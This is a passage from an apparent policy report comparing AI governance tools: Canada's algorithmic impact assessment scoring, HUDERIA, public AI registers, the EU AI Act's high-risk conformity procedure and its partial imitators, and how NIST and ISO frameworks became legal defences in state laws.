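Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking the data, keeping an audit trail and providing a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV above that.

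Because the points are added together, low scores in some areas can offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact, and zero in every other area, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. No real system would produce such answers, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters other than harm to people.

A more practical weakness is how the questionnaire handles unknown answers. Officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions it can understate the risk, because a department that never looked into a problem can score lower than one that looked and found it.

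### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, monitoring results, consulting lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision. Others depend on the score. The main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
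| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that staff completed them |
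| Approval | None | None | The department's top civil servant | The Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, departments also had to analyse how the system would affect different groups of people, by sex, age, disability and other characteristics.

The secretariat amended the directive in June 2025, so today's duties may differ in detail. Its consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed duties for Level I as well: a public notice, basic training and approval by an assistant deputy minister. It also proposed that peer reviewers examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system. The draft removed the section on consequences for breaking the directive and the duty to release government-owned source code. It kept the main difference between Levels II and III, which is who makes the final decision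 and who approves the system.

Suppose that a department builds software to decide applications for a benefit. It scores 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 29 for data. The raw score is 90, or 53 per cent, which is Level III. The department has also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent, so it can take the deduction:

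90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45 per cent.

The system is now at Level II. The 2023 duties no longer require a human to make the final decision or the department's top civil servant to approve the system. Staff need documentation but not training courses, and the department can post a notice without the fuller description. The peer review and the analysis of effects on different groups are still required.

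With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the system would have stayed at Level III. The same deduction lowers systems with raw scores between about 129 and 150 from Level IV to Level III, so they no longer need a second peer reviewer or Treasury Board approval. A system that scores 90 per cent or more stays at Level IV whatever the department does.

The deduction gives departments a reason to reduce risks early, but the safeguards they add do not always replace the ones they avoid. An audit trail and an appeal process make it easier to correct a wrongful refusal, but they do not ensure that a person looks at the application before the refusal goes out.

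Many systems score well below these thresholds. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that helps prioritize recalculations of employment insurance claims. The model had a raw score of 30 and received no deduction, but it was still at Level I and needed neither peer review nor public notice.

### Who reads the results

By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). That is not many for about 97 institutions over five years. But as with New York City's missing audits, an outsider cannot tell whether the other institutions had no such systems, had exempt ones or were ignoring the rule.

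Kaye interviewed two officials who oversee the AIA at the secretariat, and they acknowledged that quality varied. IT departments had often completed the early assessments without the legal or social expertise that many of the questions require. Departments did not have to consult the secretariat's team, but those that did tended to produce better work. As the secretariat added questions, for example on personal data, it also adjusted how many points the answers carried.

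Publication has helped immigration lawyers, for whom the assessments are the main public source on the software that sorts their clients' applications. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, was surprised to find that the department had also published its analysis by sex and age for a tool used in a youth work programme. That document helped lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. They could not have learned this from summaries like New York City's, which consist mostly of ratios.

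### What a borrower gets

The secretariat made the questionnaire easy to borrow. Anyone may reuse the code under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, offers the code to public institutions there through its own *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. The tool is also in an OECD catalogue for people who want to develop or use trustworthy AI.

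These channels are documented, but offering a tool to other governments does not mean they adopted it. Kaye notes that tools from the government of Dubai and a university in Ghana also turn self-assessment into a numerical score, but does not report that either borrowed from Canada. New South Wales's AI assessment for state agencies and US federal proposals for impact assessments also resemble Canada's approach, but resemblance alone does not establish a link.

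Still, a government that installed only the questionnaire software would get the questions, the weights and the four levels. It would not get the duty to publish or the duties at each level, because those come from the directive, which binds only Canadian federal institutions. A department in that government could score its system at Level IV and launch it without meeting the directive's requirements for that level. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this would be an incomplete transfer.

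Governments that borrow Canada's questionnaire may also get an old version. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* entry describes 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, while the current version has 65 and 41. The IDB lists version 0.10.0, which has around 80 questions in total. Canada keeps revising the questionnaire, but governments that borrow it are not required to adopt the changes.

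### HUDERIA: questions without a score

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has developed its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not appear to derive from Canada's questionnaire. According to the Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a Council committee asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to prepare the original proposal. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology in November 2024, and the first detailed supporting materials followed in February 2026.

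The first of the method's four elements is a *context-based risk analysis*, in which assessors describe the system, its purpose and the people it could affect, and make a first estimate of the risks. They also consider whether to build the system at all, because existing procedures might solve the problem better or the available data might be too poor. If the system looks harmless, they can stop after this step.

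The next element is *stakeholder engagement*, in which assessors consult people the system could harm, especially those with little influence over its design. Assessors are also supposed to consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. In the *risk and impact assessment*, they examine each possible harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The last element, a *mitigation plan*, covers how to reduce the harms and, where appropriate, how affected people can seek a remedy.

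HUDERIA lets assessors choose how to combine these judgements, whether with numbers, a matrix or a written argument. They can decide that one serious violation of rights is enough to reject a system, which avoids the Canadian problem of a grave harm being hidden in a total score. But two teams could examine the same system and reach different conclusions, with no common scale for comparing them.

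HUDERIA has no legal effect. Governments may use all of it, parts of it or none, and even its stakeholder engagement is optional. Countries that join the Council's treaty on AI must meet the treaty's own minimum requirements for managing risks, but they can use another method to meet them.

| Part | Canada's directive | The Canadian code by itself | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | The user's choice | The user's choice |
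| Object | The planned project, then the system as built | Whatever the user describes | The system and its social and legal setting |
| Method | Weighted questions | Weighted questions, perhaps an older set | Open questions about each possible harm |
| Pass mark | None; the score sets the level | None; the score sets the level | None; assessors judge whether benefits outweigh risks |
| Assessor | The department, with peer review from Level II | The user | The project team, with affected people where appropriate |
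| Disclosure | Results on a government website | None | Publication suggested |
| Consequence | Duties that increase with the level | None | A mitigation plan, if the user adopts one |

### What public registers record

A register can collect the results of such assessments, or at least show citizens which systems to ask about. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and national governments followed. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Three had a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists that agencies could add to voluntarily.

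For their 2026 comparison, Das and Guha searched for national and multinational registers in June and July of that year. They found registers in 17 countries but left out those of Australia, China and India because they could not obtain the underlying data. They added three multinational collections to the remaining 14 national registers, treating two of the collections as one. Together the sources held 8,368 records on 72 countries, including some systems that appeared more than once. Das and Guha translated the records into English with GPT-5 and matched each register's columns to 23 common fields by meaning. For example, they counted "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same field.

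Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Fifteen gave the type of technology, and 14 included a description and the stage the system had reached, such as pilot or operational. Far fewer had the fields that someone would need to check or challenge a system:

| Field | Registers that include it |
|---|---|
| External evaluation | France, United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
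| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Way to appeal | United States |

The standard fields in the other registers therefore do not show whether an outsider has evaluated a system. Canada is missing from every row, even though its departments must score risks and, from Level II up, obtain a peer review. A published AIA may contain this information, but register users have to look for it separately.

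Agencies do not always fill in a register's fields. The US register had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average each was filled in for only 55 per cent of records. Argentina's had only five fields, but all were filled in for every record. Das and Guha therefore warn against ranking registers by either measure alone.

The researchers also warn against treating registers as complete lists of government algorithms. The British government's register had 133 records and a European collection had 135 for the United Kingdom, but the researchers could match only six systems between them. Differences in names and descriptions probably hid some matches. The overlap was larger for Norway, with 48 systems in both its own register and the European collection, but that was only about a quarter of the Norwegian register.

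Das and Guha conclude that the idea of a register can spread without its design becoming more uniform. In their test for convergence, described earlier, the average similarity was 0.540 for pairs launched within two years of each other and 0.504 for other pairs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence against copying, because the test could easily have missed it. Of the 120 pairs, 82 launched within two years of each other, so the gaps in timing varied little. A government that copied a five-year-old register would have counted against the hypothesis. Also, 29 of the pairs include at least one multinational collection, which no national government designed. Das and Guha call the comparison exploratory.

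### Professional networks and international bodies

Competition between countries explains little of the spread of these tools. The rules bind a government's own departments, so a country has little reason to fear that adopting them will drive investors away. Coercion is a slightly more plausible explanation, since the IDB lends money to the governments it advises and the Council of Europe's treaty creates obligations. But the bank presents the Canadian code as something to reuse, not as a condition of a loan, and the Council lets governments choose their own method.

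There are signs of learning within Canada. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, the secretariat revised its questions after experience with earlier assessments and began its fourth review of the directive with studies of the research literature and other jurisdictions. However, studies of what other governments require do not necessarily show whether those requirements work.

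Outside Canada, emulation through professional networks and international bodies best fits the evidence. On its page, the IDB calls the Canadian tool rigorous and this kind of evaluation crucial, but cites no results from the tool's use. According to its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* page, the Council of Europe has brought officials, lawyers and technologists to Strasbourg for training in HUDERIA. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure, which works through shared training. But the evidence is mostly about organisations promoting these tools, and much less about governments adopting them.

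The same networks could explain why so many governments publish registers, but not why the registers' contents differ so much. Chile and Colombia were the most similar pair in Das and Guha's sample, with a score of 0.85. The drafting records of officials in the two countries would be a good place to look for a borrowed template.

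## The EU's checks on high-risk AI systems and their imitators

Like Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act places heavier duties on riskier systems, but it covers companies and public bodies across 27 countries, while Canada's binds only federal departments. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies an AI system as "high-risk" by its purpose rather than by a score. The maker of a high-risk system must follow a set procedure before selling it. Several governments have since adopted a similar category, but most have left out much of the procedure. The EU has postponed the procedure until December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet had to complete it.

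### What the maker of a high-risk system must do

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the kind of tool New York City's audit law targets, must first classify its system under the EU's rules. AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product such as a medical device, is high-risk if EU law requires an outside check of that product. Other systems are high-risk if their use is on a list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* gives the list's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A maker can exempt a listed system by documenting why it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people, as a tool for ranking applicants does.

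Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, contains the following duties. The company must manage risks for as long as the system is in use. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and likely misuse, and reduce them through design where it can. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". Before selling the system, the company must also test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The act does not specify the thresholds, so one company might require women's and men's selection rates to be within 10 per cent of each other while a competitor might accept 25 per cent.

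Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so if no other data would work, but must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This permission would not have solved the problem New York's auditors faced, because applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity.

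The system's accuracy must be "appropriate" for its purpose, and the company must declare the level in its instructions to buyers. The system must keep automatic logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to understand, override and stop it. Before the first sale, the company must prepare a technical file showing that the system meets all these requirements. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

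For this software, the company then performs the conformity assessment itself. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the act, examines its technical file against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark that regulated products in Europe carry, and registers the system in an EU database.

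After the sale, the company must collect data on the system's performance and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

New York City requires an outside auditor for software that the EU lets its maker assess. The New York auditor calculates only a few ratios. The maker in the EU has to examine its data, design, testing and safeguards, but it also wants to sell the product it is assessing.

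### When an outside body is necessary

A *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains when a maker needs one, and the 2026 amendments left this basic division in place:

| System | Who performs the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in the seven areas other than biometrics | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
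| Biometrics, if these are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

If a biometric system needs an outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical file, then continues to supervise the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Its certificates last at most four years for listed uses and five for products. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the AI system stops complying.

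The amended act clarifies that adding AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product's own law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose self-assessment, provided it also applies standards covering the AI requirements. Without finished standards, makers of biometric systems and some products cannot use self-assessment, which creates more work for notified bodies.

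### The forecast of a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies spread EU rules abroad. In her account, this happens only if the EU market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulators are able to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules easily by moving their business, and must find it expensive to make a separate product for Europe.

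Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively forecast that parts of the proposed AI Act would spread through both companies and legislation. They expected some companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices, worker management systems and legal technology outside Europe, but thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They also expected some governments to copy the rules, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

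Their argument about companies depends on "early forking". If complying with EU rules changes a basic feature of a product, a company that wants a non-compliant version must split its development early and maintain two sets of technology. Suppose a second version would cost €3 million a year, while supplying the compliant one outside Europe would cost an extra €1 million. The company will then sell the compliant version everywhere. But if the second version is the same software without the European paperwork, maintaining it costs almost nothing, and the company can save the €1 million by selling that version outside Europe.

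Whether companies can do this is in dispute. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) cites a more cautious forecast by Alex Engler, who expected companies to vary greatly in how well they could separate their EU operations from the rest. The act requires better training data, automatic logs and a stop button, which change the product, and removing them for Canadian customers could take extra work. It also requires a technical file, a declaration and a database entry, which leave the software as it is, so a company could prepare them for the EU alone. Canadian buyers might then get a better system without the evidence that it is better, and Canadian regulators would have no file to examine. Because the rule's purpose is evaluation, this would be a much weaker Brussels effect.

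Contracts could extend some of the act's evidence requirements to companies abroad. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examine companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a European bank relies on a credit score from a company in Nairobi, the act may apply to that company directly. Even if it does not, the bank may demand test results, audit rights and information about the data as a condition of doing business. The study uses legal texts and invented business scenarios, so it shows how the act could affect African companies but not how many it has affected.

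In a 2025 article for the think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa found that few countries had imitated the EU's AI legislation. Peru had laws that echoed the EU's approach. Bologa counted Canada and Brazil as the only countries drafting similar frameworks, but Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter approaches. Norway was adopting the EU act itself, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on most EU market rules by treaty.

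Bologa blames the act's complexity, its early timing and the cost of complying before launch. The article partly overstates the cost. It describes start-ups paying auditors before they can launch, but makers assess most of the listed uses themselves. They would still have to pay for the testing and the technical file.

Crum proposes a different model, *experimentalist governance*, in which governments facing the same uncertainty try their own rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. In this model, the EU is one participant among many and will also borrow from others. Crum argues that AI's risks are less well defined than those of earlier digital technologies, and that the act leaves much open to later interpretation. The model fits the variety of laws better than the Brussels effect does, but Crum offers it as a forecast too. For high-risk systems, governments have hardly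 begun to learn from one another's results. They have been able to read the EU's text, but not to see how its procedure works.

The forecast about companies therefore remains untested for high-risk systems. The forecast about governments has been more accurate for the EU's risk categories than for its conformity assessments, as South Korea's law shows.

### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The law defines a system as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The list shares many areas with the EU's, including energy, health care, hiring, loans and public decision-making. In education, it covers student evaluation only up to secondary school.

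| Part | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety role in certain products, or a listed use | A significant possible effect and a listed area |
| Object | The system and its maker's quality management | The operator's plans and safeguards for the system |
| Method | Tests against thresholds set in advance, data checks and a technical file | Risk management, explanation and user protection plans; an impact assessment is encouraged |
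| Pass mark | "Appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, without general figures | None |
| Assessor | Usually the maker; a notified body for some biometrics and products | The operator |
| Disclosure | Accuracy to buyers, an EU database entry, and the file to authorities | Advance notice to users; the operator keeps supporting documents |
| Consequence | No lawful sale without the assessment; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) |

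The EU's €15 million fine is more than 700 times Korea's maximum, and the gap is wider for large companies because the EU can fine them a share of turnover. CEPA contrasts Korea's fines with the EU's figure of 7 per cent of turnover, but that figure applies to practices the EU bans outright, not to breaches of the high-risk duties.

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the failures that can lead to a fine: disobeying a ministry order, not notifying users, and not appointing a required local representative. A company could therefore be fined for lacking a risk management plan only if the science ministry found the problem and ordered a correction, and the company ignored the order.

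Companies decide for themselves whether their system is high-impact, though they can ask the ministry to confirm. They must keep documents on their safeguards, but the law does not require outside approval or anything as extensive as the EU's technical file. It does improve on a purely voluntary system by requiring government agencies to give priority to products whose makers have carried out an impact assessment, which gives companies a commercial reason to do one.

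The ministry then reduced the pressure on companies further. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, describes a "minimum regulation" approach and a grace period of at least one year. Until it ends, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min, a privacy lawyer, criticised the draft implementing decree in September 2025 for leaving the list of high-impact areas unchanged. The draft also exempted companies that merely use a system from taking separate measures if the developer had met its own obligations. Min concluded that the law was largely symbolic. That is a fair description of the fines, but it goes a little too far for the law as a whole, because the ministry can order a company to stop a practice.

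The government's reason was industrial growth, and the same law supports data centres, training data and start-ups. The legislative history also makes it hard to treat the law as a simple copy of the EU's AI Act. Korean legislators had introduced a comprehensive AI bill in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the Act. In November 2024 a subcommittee merged 20 domestic bills into the final text and did not adopt the EU's outside checks or large fines.

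### Brazil, Chile and Colorado

Brazil's bill dates from 2023 and sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. In May 2024, Chile's government proposed its own risk-based bill, which has since stalled in Congress. Colorado passed its act the same month. The table describes the 2024 texts, including the version of Brazil's bill that the Senate approved that December.

| Part | Brazil's bill | Chile's bill | Colorado's act |
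|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed high-risk uses | High-risk uses, as classified by the company | Systems that make, or substantially influence, decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
| Object | The system's effects on people's rights | The system and its safeguards | The risk of discrimination |
| Method | Algorithmic impact assessment | Risk management, data governance and technical documents | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment |
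| Pass mark | None | No general figure | None; companies must use "reasonable care" |
| Assessor | The company | The company | The company using the system, or its contractor |
| Disclosure | The assessment's conclusions, except trade secrets | Information for users | Notice to affected people; records to the attorney general on request |
| Consequence | Fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover | Administrative fines | Enforcement by the attorney general under consumer protection law |

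Brazil kept substantial penalties, and its disclosure rule was stronger than the EU's in one respect, because the public would see conclusions that an EU maker can leave in its technical file. A commission of jurists had surveyed foreign laws and held hearings before proposing the text. CEPA reports that industry opposition then weakened some of the high-risk provisions in the Senate, where senators also removed social media platforms' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list before the vote. The bill then moved to the lower house.

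Chile stayed closer to the EU's list of technical duties but let companies classify their own systems and did not require official certification before sale. The government said this would protect rights without obstructing innovation. It also planned to give enforcement to a data protection agency that did not yet exist, and advance approval would have required examiners the country had not hired.

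Colorado's AI act used the EU's term "high-risk" but focused on discrimination. It dropped the conformity assessment and put many of the duties on the company using the system, which may know more than the developer about how the system affects local applicants. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but warned that a patchwork of state rules could harm technology companies, and he asked legislators to improve the act before it took effect.

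In August 2025, Colorado's legislators delayed the start of the state's AI act from February to June 30, 2026. They have since revised the act, and a federal order against state AI laws has added to the pressure on it. The table therefore shows what Colorado took from the wider debate in 2024 and is not a list of companies' current duties.

### The EU delays its own procedure

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

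The regulation cites late standards and guidance, and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities, as reasons for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. The delay did not satisfy critics of the original law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic.

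Some changes affect what companies must do. The Omnibus removes machinery from the act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for systems already on the market. If the company in the earlier example sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to new customers in 2030 without a conformity assessment. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Software changes often, so how much the exemption matters will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

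The first delays abroad came before the EU's postponement, so it cannot explain them. Colorado moved its date in August 2025, and South Korea's ministry announced that September that it would suspend fines, about ten months before the EU adopted the Omnibus. Officials in both places might have heard that Brussels was considering a pause, which Crum was already reporting in August, but both also had domestic reasons to wait. Legislators in Brazil and Chile who want a delay can now cite the EU's as a precedent, though only their debates or amendments could show that they had acted on it.

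The EU's difficulties support the argument that lighter requirements suit governments with smaller administrations. If a government cannot staff an authority or find qualified assessors, requiring outside approval could delay useful products or lead to products being certified without a proper assessment. In that case, self-assessment with later inspections may protect people better.

Limited capacity could justify leaving out notified bodies, as Chile did, but it does not explain South Korea's low fines. Large fines are no harder to write into law than small ones, and they may matter more where inspections are rare. A small administration without the experts to examine technical files can also still require companies to keep them.

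### Emulation, competition and market access

Emulation is a plausible explanation for the shared risk categories. Governments adopted them before anyone could know whether the EU's high-risk procedure prevented harm, so they could not have learned from its results. The case for emulation is strongest in Chile, whose list of duties closely resembles the EU's. It is weaker in South Korea, which had its own proposals from 2021, and in Colorado, where legislators worked with colleagues from other states on a common approach.

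Competition better explains several of the omissions. South Korea paired light enforcement with support for its AI industry, Colorado's governor worried publicly about the effect on technology companies, and Brazilian senators narrowed their bill under industry pressure. These cases don't show that any particular rival's rules prompted the changes. Crum describes similar pressure on the EU from the US government and from European companies and politicians before the postponement.

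Market access explains less than the Brussels effect would suggest. The AI Act allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. A government seeking such an agreement to help its exporters would have reason to build up qualified assessors and match the EU's technical requirements, but South Korea, Brazil and Colorado copied neither closely. Exporters also do not need a matching law at home. A Korean company can prepare an EU technical file for its European customers while following South Korea's lighter rules at home. Switzerland has taken roughly this position. According to CEPA, its authorities want to remain compatible with the EU so that Swiss companies do not suffer, but have declined to adopt the AI Act's requirements.

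## Standards bodies: turning management guidance into legal compliance

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to explain how a company can demonstrate "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk. By the time the act passed, a US agency and the international standards organisations had already published documents on managing AI. Some American legislators treated these as a test of compliance, but they were meant to help organisations manage AI, not to show that a particular product works.

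### What each document examines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance with four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (understand the system and its setting), *measure* (assess the risks) and *manage* (act on them). Companies adapt it to their own needs, and NIST does not certify them.

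Two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It contains requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's annex. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, typically valid for three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

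A European *harmonised standard* supports a particular EU law. CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, draft the AI standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

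| Part | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Harmonised standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company's choice | The company's choice, or a customer's demand | The maker's choice, for a high-risk system |
| Object | An AI system's risks where people use it | The organisation's management system | The system and its maker's quality management |
| Method | Suggested actions | An audit against the standard's clauses | Requirements that an assessor can verify |
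| Pass mark | None | Conformity with the clauses; no figure for a product's performance | Conformity with the standard; the maker may still set the figures |
| Assessor | The company | A certification body | Usually the maker; sometimes a notified body |
| Disclosure | None | A certificate | A technical file for the authorities |
| Consequence | None | Loss of the certificate, and perhaps of customers | A presumption of compliance |

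Suppose a certified company sells software that predicts which university applicants will finish their degrees. The company's procedures require it to test the software on past applicants before each release, and it has set a minimum of 75 per cent correct predictions. The software gets 78 per cent right, a manager signs the report, and the certification auditor confirms that the company followed its procedures. A university then tests the software on applicants who went to school abroad, and only 61 per cent of the predictions are correct. The software would fail the university's test if the university required 75 per cent for every group.

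The certificate was still correct, because the auditor only had to confirm that the company had set criteria and applied them. The auditor might not have looked at this product, since these audits examine a sample of an organisation's work.

A harmonised standard might not contain a figure either. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, accepts in its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that no standard can set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects standards to make companies show that their chosen measures and thresholds are appropriate. The company in the example would then have to explain why a single overall figure was enough, which is harder than showing that it had followed its own procedures.

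### From guidance to legal defence

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, gave NIST's framework two legal roles. The act required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. If they did this and met the act's other duties, the law presumed that they had used reasonable care. The act also gave companies a defence if they discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks.

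The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, has a similar defence. It also lists feedback, adversarial testing and internal review, so the drafters probably worked from Colorado's text or a source common to both. But in Texas only a company that relies on internal review has to follow a framework. Texas also left out Colorado's condition that other recognised frameworks be at least about as strict as Colorado's own act.

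Texas also names a different document, NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024. According to Dhiman, the profile covers twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests more than 200 actions. The Texas act applies to all kinds of AI, so the maker of a conventional loan-scoring model would have to defend itself with a document written mainly about systems like chatbots, or find another recognised framework.

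The defence may matter little in Texas because the act's main prohibitions for companies concern intentional wrongdoing, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully, which a company would know about without an internal review.

NIST lets companies choose the actions that suit them, so it had no need to define a minimum. When the guidance becomes a legal defence, a Texas judge has to decide without one whether a company "substantially complies". If the company has taken 120 of the suggested actions, these could be the right 120 for its product or the cheapest. Its lawyers will also want a record of every step, whether or not the step made the product safer, which encourages paperwork that is disconnected from practice.

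Both acts refer to the latest version of NIST's document, so a federal agency can change the terms of a legal defence in state law without a vote in the state legislature. This could happen soon, because NIST is revising the main framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A company worried about discrimination claims might find less help in the new edition.

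There are still good reasons for such a defence. Without it, a company that looks for violations may only be collecting evidence against itself. Naming a free public document also helps small companies that cannot afford to design their own programme. The technique was used before AI laws existed. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence in some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework, including one from NIST.

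Colorado's choice of NIST's AI framework looks more like emulation than learning. The framework was only 16 months old when Colorado passed its act, too new for legislators to know whether companies that followed it caused less harm. But it came from a respected agency, and the consultants and lawyers who advise companies on AI already knew it.

### What a crosswalk leaves out

A *crosswalk* is a table that maps the clauses of one framework onto those of another. NIST has published several, including one with Singapore in October 2023 for AI Verify, the Singapore government's testing framework and software toolkit. Singapore later mapped AI Verify onto ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has prepared documents for one framework can use a crosswalk to see which of them might serve for another.

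The trouble begins when a reader takes a match for an equivalence. Dhiman has a row for robustness, accuracy and security that covers NIST, ISO and the EU. AI Verify's principle of robustness fits the same row:

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Verify | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Lifecycle and security controls | Robustness | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
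| Method | Measures the company chooses | Tests the company defines | A checklist of processes, plus software tests for some kinds of model | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Pass mark | The company's own tolerance for risk | The company's own criteria | None | An "appropriate" level, which the maker must be able to justify |

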